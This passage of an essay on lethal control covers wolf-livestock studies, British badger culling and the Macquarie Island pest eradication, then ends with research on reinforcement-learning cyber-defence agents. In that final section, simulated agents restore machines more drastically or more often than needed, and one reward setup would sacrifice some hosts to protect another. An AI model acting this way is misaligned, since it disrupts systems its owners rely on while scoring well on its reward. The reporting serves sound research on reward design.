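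The data also covered only 59 pairs of years, so a single pair could greatly affect the results. Wolves in Wyoming killed 124 cattle in 2006 and no more than 54 in any other year. Leaving out 2006 and 2007 for Wyoming cut the prediction error of Poudyal and colleagues' model by about 98%. State totals are probably too coarse to settle the question, since most wolves in a state rarely encounter cattle.

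### Public hunting

*Elusive effects of legalized wolf hunting on human-wolf interactions* (Merz, Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues, 2025) used data from counties instead of states, covering Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington from 2005 to 2021. Idaho and Montana legalised wolf hunting in 2009, with interruptions until 2012, while Oregon and Washington never allowed it outside tribal land. The study's difference-in-differences design compares how livestock losses changed in counties where people hunted wolves with how they changed over the same years in counties without hunting. This removes the influence of constant differences between counties and of changes that affect all counties equally.

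Each hunted wolf was associated with a 2.3% fall in livestock losses that year. The average county lost three animals a year, so saving one animal took about 14 wolves. In a county that lost seven a year, it took about six. Juhlin, in *Study questions effectiveness of wolf hunting for livestock loss prevention*, gives the average as 14 wolves per cow, but the count includes sheep.

The effect compounds. If a county would lose L₀ animals without hunting, the model's estimate after hunters kill x wolves is

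L = L₀e^(−0.024x),

which is 21% lower for ten wolves and 70% lower for fifty. In the average county, ten wolves would save 0.6 of an animal and fifty about two. Each additional wolf saves less than the one before, but the curve never reaches zero, so it gives the goal of minimising losses no stopping point.

The estimate is uncertain in both directions. It mostly lost statistical significance when Merz and colleagues used only data from 2012 onward, when wolf numbers in Idaho and Montana were roughly stable. When they allowed for earlier losses to influence later hunting, an effect appeared in only one of two versions of the model. On the other hand, nobody had reliable wolf counts by county, and counties with more wolves probably have both more hunting and more attacks, which would hide some of the benefit. In a simulation of this problem, the estimated benefit rose to nearly 4% per wolf.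 Hunting may also have kept the wolf population, and therefore livestock losses, from growing.

Neil Carter, the senior author, said in the University of Michigan's *Hunting wolves reduces livestock deaths measurably, but minimally, according to new study* that the effect was not "particularly consistent, widespread or strong". Hunting also didn't measurably reduce the number of wolves that government agents had to kill. Killing each one cost an average of $9,617 in Idaho. Merz and colleagues point out that hunters usually kill wolves months after the grazing season's attacks and don't select the wolves that attacked.

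Better evidence may not change how many wolves people hunt, because an agency can still have a reason to continue even if much of the livestock argument fails. Montana's hunters and trappers killed 297 wolves in 2024, a year in which wolves killed 62 livestock there, according to Michigan Public's *New study raises questions about effectiveness of wolf hunting* (2025). The state later set a quota of 458. Brian Wakeling, who runs its game management bureau, said that the quota followed lawmakers' wishes, and that apart from livestock, the main reason people gave was probably concern for wild game such as deer and elk.

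### Killing the wolves that attacked

Government agents usually target a particular pack. Bradley, Robinson and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Wolf Removal on Livestock Depredation Recurrence and Wolf Recovery*, compared how soon attacks resumed when agents removed all of a pack, part of it or none. The study covered nearly 1,000 attacks by about 150 packs in Idaho, Montana and Wyoming between 1989 and 2008, according to The Wildlife Society's *Wolf pack size has big impact on livestock attacks*. Over about five years, removing part of the pack reduced the risk of another attack by 29%, and removing the whole pack reduced it by 79%.

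Partial removal also worked better when it was done quickly. Eklund, López-Bao and colleagues (2017), in *Limited evidence on the effectiveness of interventions to reduce livestock predation*, report that it achieved the full 29% reduction only within a week of the attack. The reduction was 14% after a week and 1% after two weeks.

These effects are much larger than those of hunting, so killing wolves where attacks happen does help. But the best result came from killing the whole pack, including any wolves that had never attacked livestock. This eliminates wolves from one territory, and it works until others move in. Eklund and colleagues note that when past campaigns wiped out a predator across a whole region, its attacks on livestock stopped, so the Biological Survey was right on that point.

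The evidence that targeting particular animals protects livestock is better for coyotes. In research that Eklund and colleagues reviewed, selectively removing adult or breeding coyotes cut the risk to sheep by nearly three-quarters. In another study, shooting coyotes from aircraft before the grazing season, without selecting particular animals, reduced sheep losses by 63% compared with pastures where control began only with the grazing season. However, this required killing an average of 5.7 coyotes, compared with 2.0 in the other pastures.

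### The farm next door

Bradley and colleagues looked for new attacks only within the pack's territory. If a pack broke up and its survivors killed livestock elsewhere, the study would have missed those attacks.

Santiago-Avila, Cornman and Treves (2018), in *Killing wolves to prevent predation on livestock*, examined the effect on neighbouring farms as well as the farm attacked. From 1998 to 2014, Michigan officials responded to some attacks by trapping and shooting wolves, and to others with only advice or deterrents. The federal government granted and withdrew permission to kill wolves about a dozen times, for reasons unrelated to any one farm. This made the comparison somewhat like an experiment, although field agents still chose where to use the permission. When officials killed wolves, the risk of another attack within the same square mile that year was 27% lower than when they did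 not. At distances of up to 5.4 kilometres it was 22% higher, which suggested that protecting one farm increased the risk to its neighbours. Neither difference was statistically significant, and officials had killed wolves after only 31 of the 199 attacks.

The figure for the neighbours is also doubtful. The published hazard ratio, which compares the risk with and without killing, is 1.78, an increase of 78%, not 22%. But the model multiplies the ratio by 0.97 each day, so the risk is higher for about three weeks and lower after that. A simpler version, which assumed a constant effect, put the neighbours' risk 54% lower, though this wasn't significant either. The Michigan records are therefore weak evidence that killing wolves moves attacks elsewhere.

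The possibility still matters because, according to Santiago-Avila and colleagues, neighbours who suffered the displaced attacks might conclude that the wolf problem was growing and ask for more killing. Control would then extend to neighbouring farms because of the side effects of protecting the first one.

A British disease-control programme gives stronger evidence of harm outside a culled area. Badgers can infect cattle with tuberculosis, and from 1998 to 2005 the government tested whether killing badgers would reduce the disease in cattle. Officials chose ten groups of three areas in England, each area about 100 square kilometres. In each group they randomly assigned one area to widespread culling, one to culling only around infected farms, and one to no culling. The trial's scientists reported in 2007 that cattle outbreaks were 23% lower inside the widely culled areas but about 25% higher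 in the surrounding two kilometres. They thought culling had disrupted badger groups, so the survivors travelled further and spread the disease. Ministers had already stopped the localised culling in 2003, after an analysis linked it to a 27% increase in outbreaks. In 2024 Paul Torgerson and colleagues reanalysed the widespread culls and found no effect on cattle in the models they considered most suitable. Cathal Mills and two of the trial's scientists, Rosie Woodroffe and Christl Donnelly, ran their own reanalysis and upheld the original findings. Random assignment made the comparison fairer, but with only ten groups the choice of model could still change the result.

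### Dogs, fences and the shortage of trials

Few studies have tested livestock protection that carefully. Eklund and colleagues read 562 studies in full and found only 21 with a suitable comparison group, four of which tested predator removal. In *Carnivore conservation needs evidence-based livestock protection* (2018), van Eeden, Eklund and colleagues brought together four reviews covering 114 studies. They found few controlled tests of either lethal or non-lethal methods, though the standard of evidence was higher for the non-lethal ones. Guard animals, enclosures and fladry (a line of hanging cloth strips that wolves hesitate to cross) had the most consistent support.

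Some of the reported effects are large. Guard dogs on open range reduced coyote kills by 92% for lambs and 73% for ewes. In Slovenia, shutting sheep in barns at night cut the risk from wolves by three-quarters. But a barrier that stops one predator can help another. Pole enclosures kept hyenas out better than bush enclosures did, but leopard attacks were three and a half times as likely with poles. In one trial, fladry kept wolves away from livestock for 60 days, after which they crossed it and killed again. It didn't deter coyotes at all. Eklund and colleagues found no published controlled evaluation of electric fences against carnivores, although these fences are widely recommended.

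Controlled tests are especially important here because people tend to kill predators after a year of unusually high losses, and losses at such a site often fall the next year whatever anyone does. Treves and Khorozyan (2025), in *Robust inference and errors in studies of wildlife control*, simulated sets of 50 sites where removing predators had no effect, but where the number removed depended on earlier losses. Before-and-after comparisons without random assignment showed a false effect about half the time, and about three-quarters of the time when the dependence was stronger. With random assignment, false effects appeared about 4% to 8% of the time. The 1973 results for M-44s came from a before-and-after comparison without random assignment.

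### Wolf policy in 2026

Wolves kill a tiny share of western cattle. Montana's reported losses to wolves in 2012 were 67 cattle out of about 2.5 million, or one in 37,000. About 18% of those cattle were in the western part of the state, where the wolves lived, and the share there was about one in 6,700. These counts miss carcasses that nobody found or could link to a wolf, but the true figure would have to be many times higher for wolves to seriously threaten the industry as a whole.

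President Trump has argued that ending federal protection for wolves would help ranchers. Ranchers support the change, but *Trump Targets Big Bad Wolves* (Bolster and Aldhous, 2026) reports that his lifting of tariffs on foreign beef was hurting their incomes.

An industry average doesn't help a rancher whose own herd is under attack. In *WDFW Approves The Removal Of Two SE Washington Wolves*, Vaagen (2026) reports that ranchers in Asotin County, in south-eastern Washington, had lost cattle repeatedly since the previous November even though they rode the range daily and moved calves to safer pastures. They had already done much of what opponents of lethal control recommend. Many farmers also have little money to absorb a loss or pay for more protection. Fletcher (2026) notes in *As wolf populations grow, state expects a Western Washington increase* that Washington ranked 50th in the country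 for farmers' take-home pay in 2024. Wildlife managers also argue that killing a few wolves gives ranchers short-term relief and can reduce hostility towards the rest, as High Country News describes in *Killing wolves to protect cattle may backfire*.

Washington's programme is fairly close to the herder's rule. The state had at least 270 wolves at the end of 2025, and 90% of its known packs had no known attacks on livestock that year, according to Minbashian's *New State Report Shows Continued Wolf Recovery in Washington* (2026). East Idaho News' *Gray wolf population in Washington state surges to highest recorded level* reports that people killed six wolves over livestock conflicts, four of them in state removals. In June 2026 the state authorised killing one or two wolves from the Tucannon pack after recording three confirmed livestock deaths and five probable injuries. Western Livestock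 Journal's *WDFW authorizes removal from Tucannon Pack* (2026) lists the measures ranchers had already tried, including range riding, delaying the release of calves and removing sick animals.

However, limiting how many wolves can be killed under each decision doesn't limit the total. In September the state authorised killing one or two wolves from the Couse pack, in the same part of Washington, and staff killed one (Western Livestock Journal, *WDFW lethally removes wolf from Couse Pack*, 2026). By the end of the month the director had approved killing more (Vaagen, *WDFW OKs Removal Of Additional Wolves From SE Washington*, 2026).

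Federal officials wrote a firmer stopping rule for Mexican wolves, a rare south-western subspecies. In a memo of 4 August, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) allowed agents one month to kill or capture a single wolf after repeated attacks on livestock, and told them to stop once they had it. Agents could take any uncollared wolf in the area and did not have to find the one responsible for the attacks.

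The federal plan for western Washington, which Wildlife Services released in November 2026, is broader. According to *USDA approves western Washington wolf removals* (Wallace, 4 December 2026), it covers federally protected wolves that threaten people or property, including livestock, and wolves that have lost their fear of people. Some wolves could therefore be killed before they attack anything. The Fish and Wildlife Service must first find a demonstrable threat and rule out relocation and other non-lethal methods. When several wolves are involved, it may authorise one or two removals at a time and then reassess. However, the plan does not set a number of livestock losses that would trigger a removal. If the review takes more than two weeks, Bradley and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that killing part of a pack will prevent the next attack.

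Wildlife Services expects requests to kill up to 15% of the protected wolves each year, or about 11 of the 74 counted at the end of 2025, and says the share could be higher. Its modelling suggests that people could remove as many as 15 wolves without causing a decline. Stefan Ekernas of Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, objects that killing 15% a year "removes any opportunity for wolves to recover". He also says the agency acted without involving the public. If the modelling is right, Ekernas overstates the effect, since the population could still grow, though more slowly. Slower growth could still work against ranchers who want fewer protections, because Washington will not lift its own endangered listing until at least four successful breeding pairs live in the western part of the state. The latest count found none there.

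## Removing invasive predators from Macquarie Island

In the northern Rockies, killing a whole wolf pack protected livestock until other wolves moved in. A remote island may have no nearby predators to replace the ones killed, so if an agency can kill every rat there and stop new ones from landing, the island's birds stay protected and nobody has to kill rats there again. Tasmania's Parks and Wildlife Service did this on Macquarie Island, about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica, where it eradicated five introduced species between 1988 and 2014.

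Sealers found the island in 1810. They probably brought cats on purpose, while rats and mice came ashore by accident. Later crews released rabbits and weka, a flightless New Zealand bird, as food, according to *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (2016) by Keith Springer, who managed the last and largest of the eradications. Millions of seabirds bred on the island, including petrels, which nest in burrows and usually come ashore only at night. Those habits protect them from predatory birds but not from cats or rats. A parakeet and a rail that lived nowhere else died out.

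In the 1970s a biologist estimated that cats were killing 60,000 seabirds a year. The Service had controlled cats on and off since 1975, and in 1998 it set out to remove them all. It removed the last one in 2000. That May, observers confirmed that grey petrels were breeding on the island after an absence of more than 80 years.

### Why the rabbits multiplied

Rabbits then stripped much of the island's vegetation. Bare slopes eroded, and one landslide killed hundreds of king penguins, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island’s astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits*.

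Since 1978 rangers had kept rabbits down with the Myxoma virus, which blinds and often kills them. Terauds, Doube and colleagues, in *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact*, estimated that the population fell from about 355,000 in 1977 to between 20,000 and 30,000 within ten years, then climbed to about 222,000 by late 2005. (Other estimates are lower, partly because observers with binoculars missed more than half the rabbits that a thermal camera could detect.)

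In 2009 a team led by Dana Bergstrom of the Australian Antarctic Division blamed the removal of the cats, which had been eating rabbits as well as seabirds. Dowding, Murphy and colleagues replied in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* that the Myxoma virus had been failing at the same time. Supplies became irregular in 1999, the manufacturer made its last batch in October 2000, and that batch expired in April 2002. Blood samples from 2004 showed that many rabbits had survived exposure to the virus. The rabbits also had plenty to eat after twenty years of regrowth, and several warm autumns may have helped their young survive.

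Dowding and colleagues doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits. Cats had lived on the island for about 60 years when the rabbits arrived, and the rabbits flourished anyway. Bergstrom's team had calculated that the cats could eat 4,000 to 13,700 rabbits a year, but 2,000 breeding females could produce almost 40,000 young a year. Springer, one of the critics, worked for the agency that had removed the cats.

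Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, answered that the early cats had millions of seabirds to eat and turned to rabbits only as the seabirds disappeared. They also reran their model with the number of rabbits that rangers had hit each year with virus-soaked air-gun pellets. On the lower of two sets of rabbit counts, the result was

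log₁₀(rabbits) = constant + 0.165 (if there are no cats) − 0.00034 × (virus hits).

Removing the cats multiplied the rabbit population by about 1.46 (10^0.165), adding an estimated 20,000 rabbits. The estimate from the higher counts was about 40,000, and in that analysis the virus had no statistically significant effect.

They called the virus's effect small, but their figure of 0.00034 is for a single hit. About 485 hits in a year would have lowered rabbit numbers as much as the cats did, and the scale on their chart of annual hits runs to 1,600. They also assumed that the virus had almost no effect from 2003, so the model had only about two years with working virus but no cats, which is too little to separate the two causes. The virus may also have made the cats more effective, since a blinded rabbit is easier to catch. Removing the cats probably contributed to the increase, as Dowding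 and colleagues allow, but nobody can say how much.

The Service had expected rabbits to increase somewhat once the cats were gone. Its 1996 plan for the cats included money for the virus, though Bergstrom and colleagues point out that only one sentence of the plan dealt with this increase. The plan depended on a continued supply of the virus, but the manufacturer stopped making it. Waiting to remove all the invasive mammals at once would have avoided this problem, but cats would have gone on killing seabirds. No one then had a way to clear rats and rabbits from an island of 12,785 hectares. Even in 2004, when planning for the next programme began, the largest island cleared of ship rats covered only 1,000 hectares, and the largest cleared of mice only 800.

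### Poison from the air

The new programme targeted rabbits, rats and mice together. In June 2007 the Australian and Tasmanian governments committed A$24.7 million to it. Helicopters would scatter poisoned cereal pellets over the whole island, and hunters with dogs would then look for surviving rabbits. The poison, brodifacoum, stops blood from clotting. It is dangerous to birds, but it has the best record of eliminating rodents. The team chose winter for the baiting because many birds are away then and the pests have less to eat.

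In 2010 the ship left about a month late, and cloud and wind then grounded the helicopters for weeks. The team stopped in July after baiting about a tenth of the island, because continuing into spring would have poisoned returning birds with no assurance of finishing. Even so, searchers found 960 dead birds over the following months, including 385 kelp gulls, 306 northern giant petrels and 230 skuas (large predatory seabirds). Springer and Carmichael (2012) describe what happened next in *Non-Target Species Management for the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project*.

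The two governments reviewed the project and concluded that abandoning it would do more harm than finishing it, but they required more protection for the birds. New Zealand specialists suggested reducing the number of poisoned rabbits that birds could scavenge. In February 2011 the team released a second virus, rabbit haemorrhagic disease, which affects only rabbits. It killed 80% to 90% of them within three months. The carcasses had to rot or disappear before the poison arrived, but releasing the virus earlier would have let the plants regrow and given the surviving rabbits something better to eat than bait.

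The team also started baiting a month earlier, so that more carcasses would decompose before the skuas returned in spring. Searchers buried the dead animals they found, but scavengers had already reached about 75% of the rabbits and other target animals. Observers removed all the pellets within five metres of each wandering albatross nest. A mouse could live its whole life inside that circle without coming across a pellet, so they put four enclosed bait stations there.

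By July helicopters had covered the island twice and some areas three times. Searchers found 1,464 dead birds, more than in 2010, but the helicopters had spread about twelve times as much bait, so the number of dead birds per tonne fell from 38 to about 5. Springer and Carmichael attribute most of this drop to the rabbit virus. That explanation is plausible for giant petrels, which fed on dead rabbits and whose deaths per tonne fell by 90%. But kelp gulls mostly died from eating the pellets themselves, and their deaths per tonne fell by 87%. Something besides the virus must have helped, or the small area baited in 2010 may have held a large share of the gulls.

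Some regulators considered only how many protected birds the poison would kill. Springer and Carmichael complain that the resulting permit conditions could have grounded helicopters in good weather. A second failure would have killed birds for nothing and almost certainly ended the funding. Springer and Carmichael were defending their own project, but a regulator told only to minimise poisoning would never allow the bait, no matter how many chicks the rats ate each year.

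The hunters expected more than a hundred rabbits to survive. They killed 13, including a litter of four, and found the last in November 2011. The project required at least two years of monitoring before anyone could declare success. The teams walked more than 92,000 kilometres, recording their routes by GPS to find areas they had missed. Three dogs trained to detect rodents joined them in 2013. In April 2014 Springer announced that nobody had detected a rabbit, rat or mouse for two and a half years. The project had cost about A$20 million, or roughly A$1,600 a hectare.

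### Recovery since 2014

Tussock grass now grows taller than a person on slopes that rabbits had grazed bare. Antarctic terns responded almost at once. *Ecological Restoration of Sub-Antarctic Macquarie Island* (Springer, 2012) reports that the share of their nests on the main island's beaches and attached rock stacks, rather than on offshore stacks, rose from 9% in the 2009–10 season to 51% two years later.

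Petrels have recovered more slowly. In the 1970s cats ate an estimated 11,000 white-headed petrels a year, and only 15% of nests produced a fledged chick. About 80% do now, according to the researchers' article in The Conversation, *Ridding Macquarie Island of pests pays off as seabirds come back*. There are about 12,800 pairs of white-headed petrels, but their numbers are growing by only 1% a year and would take 70 years to double at that rate. Blue petrels number in the thousands and grey petrels in the low hundreds. Both are growing by more than 10% a year, fast enough to double in about seven years. Petrel populations remain far below what the island could support, and full recovery will probably take several more decades, according to the NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *The recovery of burrowing petrels on Macquarie Island following invasive predator control*.

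The poison also killed birds, including northern giant petrels. Searchers found 693 of these petrels dead over the two years, equal to about 18% of the breeding adults counted in 2010–11, although some of the dead may not have been breeders. *Macquarie Island's northern giant petrels and the impacts of pest eradication* put the chance that the population would return to 2009 levels by 2017 at more than 50%. In 2024 Kris Carlyon, a wildlife biologist for the Tasmanian government, said the affected species were returning to their former numbers.

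Hundreds of skuas died from poison, and the survivors lost the rabbits they had eaten for more than a century. The number of nests fell by almost half before starting to recover, according to the NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *How rabbit eradication has impacted the brown skua population on Macquarie Island*. Springer had expected a lasting decline, because the rabbits had probably been supporting more skuas than the island otherwise could.

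### The record on other islands

*The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts to eradicate introduced vertebrates from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Its 88% success rate excludes islands where the animals later returned, which the last column of the table counts as failures.

| Target | Attempts | Succeeded | Failed | Reinvaded | Published success rate | Rate counting reinvasions as failures |
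|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 820 | 545 | 74 | 135 | 88% | 72% |
| Cats | 117 | 80 | 12 | 5 | 87% | 82% |
| Mice | 91 | 51 | 19 | 7 | 73% | 66% |
| Rabbits and hares | 89 | 74 | 7 | 1 | 91% | 90% |
| All vertebrates | 1,550 | 1,081 | 146 | 167 | 88% | 78% |

The remaining attempts had none of the three outcomes. Rats survived eradication attempts on fewer islands than they later returned to, so keeping them out can be harder than killing them. The true failure rate may be higher, since people tend not to report failures.

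An eradication counts as successful when the target species is gone, whether or not native wildlife has recovered. In *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains*, Jones, Holmes and colleagues (2016) found that 236 native species had benefited on 181 islands. Seven species had suffered lasting harm. Four threatened species had improved enough to move to a lower category of extinction risk.

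These results are impressive, but people had reintroduced 215 of the 596 populations that benefited, so eradication made their return possible but wasn't enough by itself. Monitoring was also poor. Only 22 studies, covering 63 species, documented specific responses, and few looked at whole ecosystems. Jones and colleagues therefore think the benefits are undercounted. The harms could be undercounted too, and several of the researchers worked for organisations that promote or carry out eradications. Still, the harms would have to be enormously undercounted to outweigh gains this large.

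### When elimination is proportionate

The equation for coyote numbers used earlier needs one more term to show why an island is different. Let I be the number of animals arriving from elsewhere each year:

N′ = N(1 + b)(1 − m) + I.

Once N is zero, next year's population equals I, so if I is also zero, the population stays at zero and the killing can end. Coyotes lived on an open continent, where survivors and newcomers could always refill an empty district. Macquarie is 1,500 kilometres from Tasmania, so a rat can realistically arrive only by ship. Keeping rodents off the ships still takes constant attention. Staff found mouse droppings in cargo delivered after the baiting, and in 2014 they caught a mouse in the cargo area in Hobart shortly before a supply voyage. A detection dog now checks cargo at both ends of the voyage.

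Eradication also requires a method that reaches every animal and kills them faster than the survivors breed, according to PestSmart, an Australian guide to pest control. Helicopters and the poison brodifacoum made that possible for rats on Macquarie. Before they were available, trying to eliminate the rats would have meant killing them every year indefinitely.

Where every animal can be removed, the distinction between offenders and the rest of the threat class matters much less. Sparing a rat that had never eaten an egg would have made no sense, because its descendants would eat them. Killing every rat was not overbroad, since lasting protection required it. The eradication also didn't endanger any species, because rats, mice and rabbits are abundant elsewhere. The island's birds and plants had evolved without them, so removing them brought the ecosystem closer to its original state, whereas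 wolves were native to Yellowstone and removing them took away part of its ecosystem. But removing an introduced animal isn't always safe. The cats on Macquarie were introduced too, and removing them may have harmed the vegetation.

The second programme's goal covered vegetation, seabirds and invertebrates together, so the deaths of gulls and petrels counted as harm to weigh against the benefits, and the governments had grounds to demand changes after 2010. Harm to the rats, mice and rabbits did not count under this goal, and an opponent of killing them could fairly object to that. Yet controlling the rabbits indefinitely might have led to more deaths than eradicating them. Even with only the 2,000 breeding females in Dowding and colleagues' example, almost 40,000 rabbits would have to die each year to keep the population from growing. Four years of deaths at that rate would exceed the 100,000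 to 150,000 rabbits that Springer and Carmichael estimated were on the island before the eradication.

This argument depends on complete eradication. If a few breeding rats had survived, the population would have recovered within years, and the poisoned birds would have died for no lasting benefit. An agency therefore needs good reason to expect success before it starts, and a way to tell afterwards whether it has succeeded. In 2010 the team had a sound method and enough money, but because of a late ship and bad weather, the attempt killed hundreds of seabirds without eradicating the rats.

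## AI agents given something to defend

Researchers can rerun a software agent's work under different instructions, which nobody could do with the coyote campaign. They can separately train two agents to guard a simulated computer network, each under a different scoring rule, and count every action each takes.

### A simulated network under attack

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used simulation of this kind, a 2022 competition called CAGE Challenge 2. Its network has 13 computers, called hosts. Five are ordinary user machines, three are enterprise servers that support them, and one belongs to the defender. The other four, including the critical operational server, keep a factory running.

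The attacker starts with full control of one user machine and tries to reach the operational server. To take each new machine, it has to find a weakness, break in with limited access and then raise that access to full control. There are three attackers. One knows the shortest route, one explores the network methodically, and one does nothing.

The defender takes one action at each time step. It can watch the network or examine a single machine. It can set up a decoy, a fake service that wastes the attacker's time. It can remove an attacker that has only limited access. Or it can restore a machine to a known clean state, which works even against an attacker with full control but interrupts whatever the machine was doing. The reward at each step is

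R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10k,

where h is the number of ordinary hosts the attacker fully controls and s is the number of servers. The term r is 1 if the defender restored a machine, and k is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. (The formula subtracts 1 from h because the defender can never dislodge the attacker from its first machine.)

The goal here is to minimise losses, with a penalty for one kind of intervention, restoring a machine. The penalty is the same as for leaving a server in the attacker's hands for one step, or an ordinary host for ten. Restoring an ordinary host is therefore worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise hold it for more than ten steps or use it to reach something more valuable.

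The defender can't eliminate the threat, because the attacker always keeps its first machine and the defender has no way to block the attacker's address. The simulation can show whether an agent acts too early or too drastically, but not whether it would wipe out every attacker if it could.

Almost all the competitors' agents scored zero, the maximum, against the attacker that did nothing, which means they never took the penalty for restoring a machine. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined the entries that finished first and third. Against this attacker, both stayed idle at nearly every step, even though decoys and removals carried no penalty. So an agent with something to protect doesn't always act against whatever might harm it. But these agents may have had unusually good grounds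 for restraint. Competitors knew the three attackers in advance, and many of the best entries identified the attacker and then switched to a policy trained against it.

Both agents were less restrained against active attackers. About 65% to 70% of their restorations were more drastic than the break-in required, because the attacker had only limited access to the machine and removal would have worked just as well without the penalty.

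The agents may have been unsure how far the attacker had got. Between a fifth and a quarter of successful break-ins gave the attacker full control at once, and removal fails in those cases. Even so, trying removal first on a server should have lost fewer points on average. Restoring immediately loses the defender 1 point. Removal loses nothing if it works and 2 points if it fails (1 for the extra step and 1 for restoring the server afterwards), which averages 0.4 to 0.5. The estimate leaves out anything else the attacker might do with the extra step, which could matter near the operational server, where a disruption loses the defender 10 points.

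The winning agent also spent about 56% of its actions on removals, although only about one removal in 200 was on a machine where removal could work. The reward formula doesn't penalize removal, so nothing discouraged the agent from trying it so often. On a real network, people might be using those machines. Claypoole and colleagues argue that the penalty for removing or restoring should depend on how many users it affects and what those users do.

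### Simple rewards and costly actions

The detailed reward might be part of the problem. In *Less is more?*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) compared a reward that counts every compromised machine with rewards that depend on a single outcome. They used a simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, in which the machines form a line and the attacker enters at a fixed point, attacks on 90% of steps and always succeeds.

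The researchers trained agents under three rewards. One gave +1 whenever a step ended with no compromised machines, another gave −1 only when every machine was compromised, and the third gave −1 for each compromised machine. They judged the agents by the number of machines compromised during each step, including any that the defender cleaned up before the step ended. If the attacker moves first, the lowest possible average is 0.90 compromised machines per step, because nine attacks in ten succeed before the defender can respond.

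Agents rewarded for a clean network averaged 0.90 compromised machines at every network size from 2 to 50 machines. Agents penalised for each compromised machine matched that on the smallest network but averaged 7.68 on the largest. Agents penalised only for total loss did worst, averaging 19.72. As these agents improve, total loss becomes rarer, so they receive fewer penalties to learn from.

The advantage of the clean-network reward disappeared on larger networks when the defender moved first and had no decoys. With 50 machines, agents trained on this reward averaged 12.68 compromised machines, compared with 8.30 for agents trained on the per-machine penalty. Because the attacker moved last in each step, the network could end a step clean only about one time in ten, so agents trained on the clean-network reward rarely earned anything. With decoys, these agents kept networks of up to 20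 machines clean.

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) extended the comparison to a faster version of the CAGE network and counted the defenders' actions. They report that simple rewards led to "sparing use of costly defensive actions", even though the rewards included no penalty for those actions. The table gives averages over 100 steps. In CAGE, the "clean network" reward also required that the attacker had got no further than the user machines, and the "worst outcome" was disruption of the operational server.

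| Reward | Price of restoring | Restorations, CAGE | Machines compromised per step, CAGE | Disruptions of operational server, CAGE | Restorations, Yawning Titan with attacker first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for a clean network | None | 66 | 1.29 | 0.28 | 100 |
| +1 for a clean network, −1 for the worst outcome | None | 75 | 1.35 | 2.56 | 100 |
| −1 for the worst outcome only | None | 29 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 68 |
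| Detailed reward | 1 in CAGE, 0.5 in Yawning Titan | 86 | 1.41 | 0.03 | 81 |

In CAGE, the only reward that penalized restoration produced the most restorations. Bates and colleagues think the penalty was the cause. Restoring a user machine carried the same penalty as leaving it compromised for ten steps, so agents mostly left those machines alone and restored enterprise hosts 57 times in 100 steps. Agents rewarded for a clean network restored user machines 63 times and enterprise hosts only 3 times. Leaving user machines compromised let the attacker keep a base from which to return. The Biological Survey's hunters had a similar problem when they cleared federal land but not the private land beside it.

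This result counts against a simple version of the argument about protective goals. The agent took a disruptive action less often under a reward that did not penalize it than under one that did. But it still interrupted a machine often, with 66 restorations in 100 steps.

The results in Yawning Titan suggest the opposite. When the attacker moved first, agents rewarded for a clean network restored a machine on every step. The attacker was idle on about ten steps in 100. The agents had already cleaned the network on the step before, so their restorations on those idle steps repaired nothing. The formula for minimising losses allows this, since these agents received no penalty for restoring machines. Agents trained on the detailed reward restored less often but left far more machines compromised, an average of 5.65 per step compared with 0.90.

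Decoys changed this behaviour. When the defender moved first and could use them, agents rewarded for a clean network set decoys on 99 steps out of 100 and restored a machine on fewer than one. Almost all their actions were still preemptive, but the decoys interrupted nobody in the simulation. On a working network, decoys would also take money and staff time, which the simulation ignores. So how often an agent takes drastic action depends on whether it has a milder option that works in time, as well as on how heavily its designers penalise drastic actions.

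The best reward also depends on which asset matters most. The detailed reward left more of the CAGE network compromised but protected the operational server best, with 0.03 disruptions per 100 steps compared with 0.28 for the clean-network reward. Bates and colleagues suggest that if protecting that server is all that matters, the best defense may be to sacrifice the enterprise hosts to keep the attacker stuck near its target. They consider this unacceptable on a real network. An agent that protects one machine this way would be doing what it is rewarded for, at the expense of machines its owner also needs.

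Designers can't easily remove these problems by choosing better reward values. Yawning Titan's original reward subtracts 10 for isolating a machine and 1 for restoring one, and adds 0.5 for doing nothing. Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for these values. To set them well, designers would have to know how much work each interruption prevents, which varies by machine.

CAGE Challenge 4 measures more of this harm directly than the earlier challenge, which penalized interruptions to users only crudely. According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), the simulated network has ordinary users, and the defender loses points when they can't do their work, whether the attacker caused the interruption or the defender did by blocking a connection or taking a machine out of service. Restoring a machine now takes five steps.

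### How much authority defenders have in 2026

Agents in these simulations act without human approval, but most defensive agents built on language models can't. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorted 35 such systems by how much they could do without a person's approval. Five carried out a whole task on their own, 10 did parts of the work but needed approval at critical points, 15 assisted a human operator, and 5 only made recommendations. Of 47 systems built to attack networks, usually to test their security, 39 worked from start to finish without approval.

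Shahriar and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the risks developers are willing to accept. Disconnecting a machine to stop an intruder can also stop a business from working, so defenders have more to lose from a mistake than researchers attacking a test network do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can.

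The survey covers systems in research papers, so it is better evidence of what developers build than of what companies use. Companies seem to be cautious too. In Darktrace's *How to evaluate AI vendors*, only 14% of surveyed security professionals said they let AI act without human approval, and 74% were limiting its autonomy until they could better understand its decisions. Darktrace sells AI security products, so it has an interest in presenting explanations as what other products lack, but it has little reason to understate customers' trust in AI.

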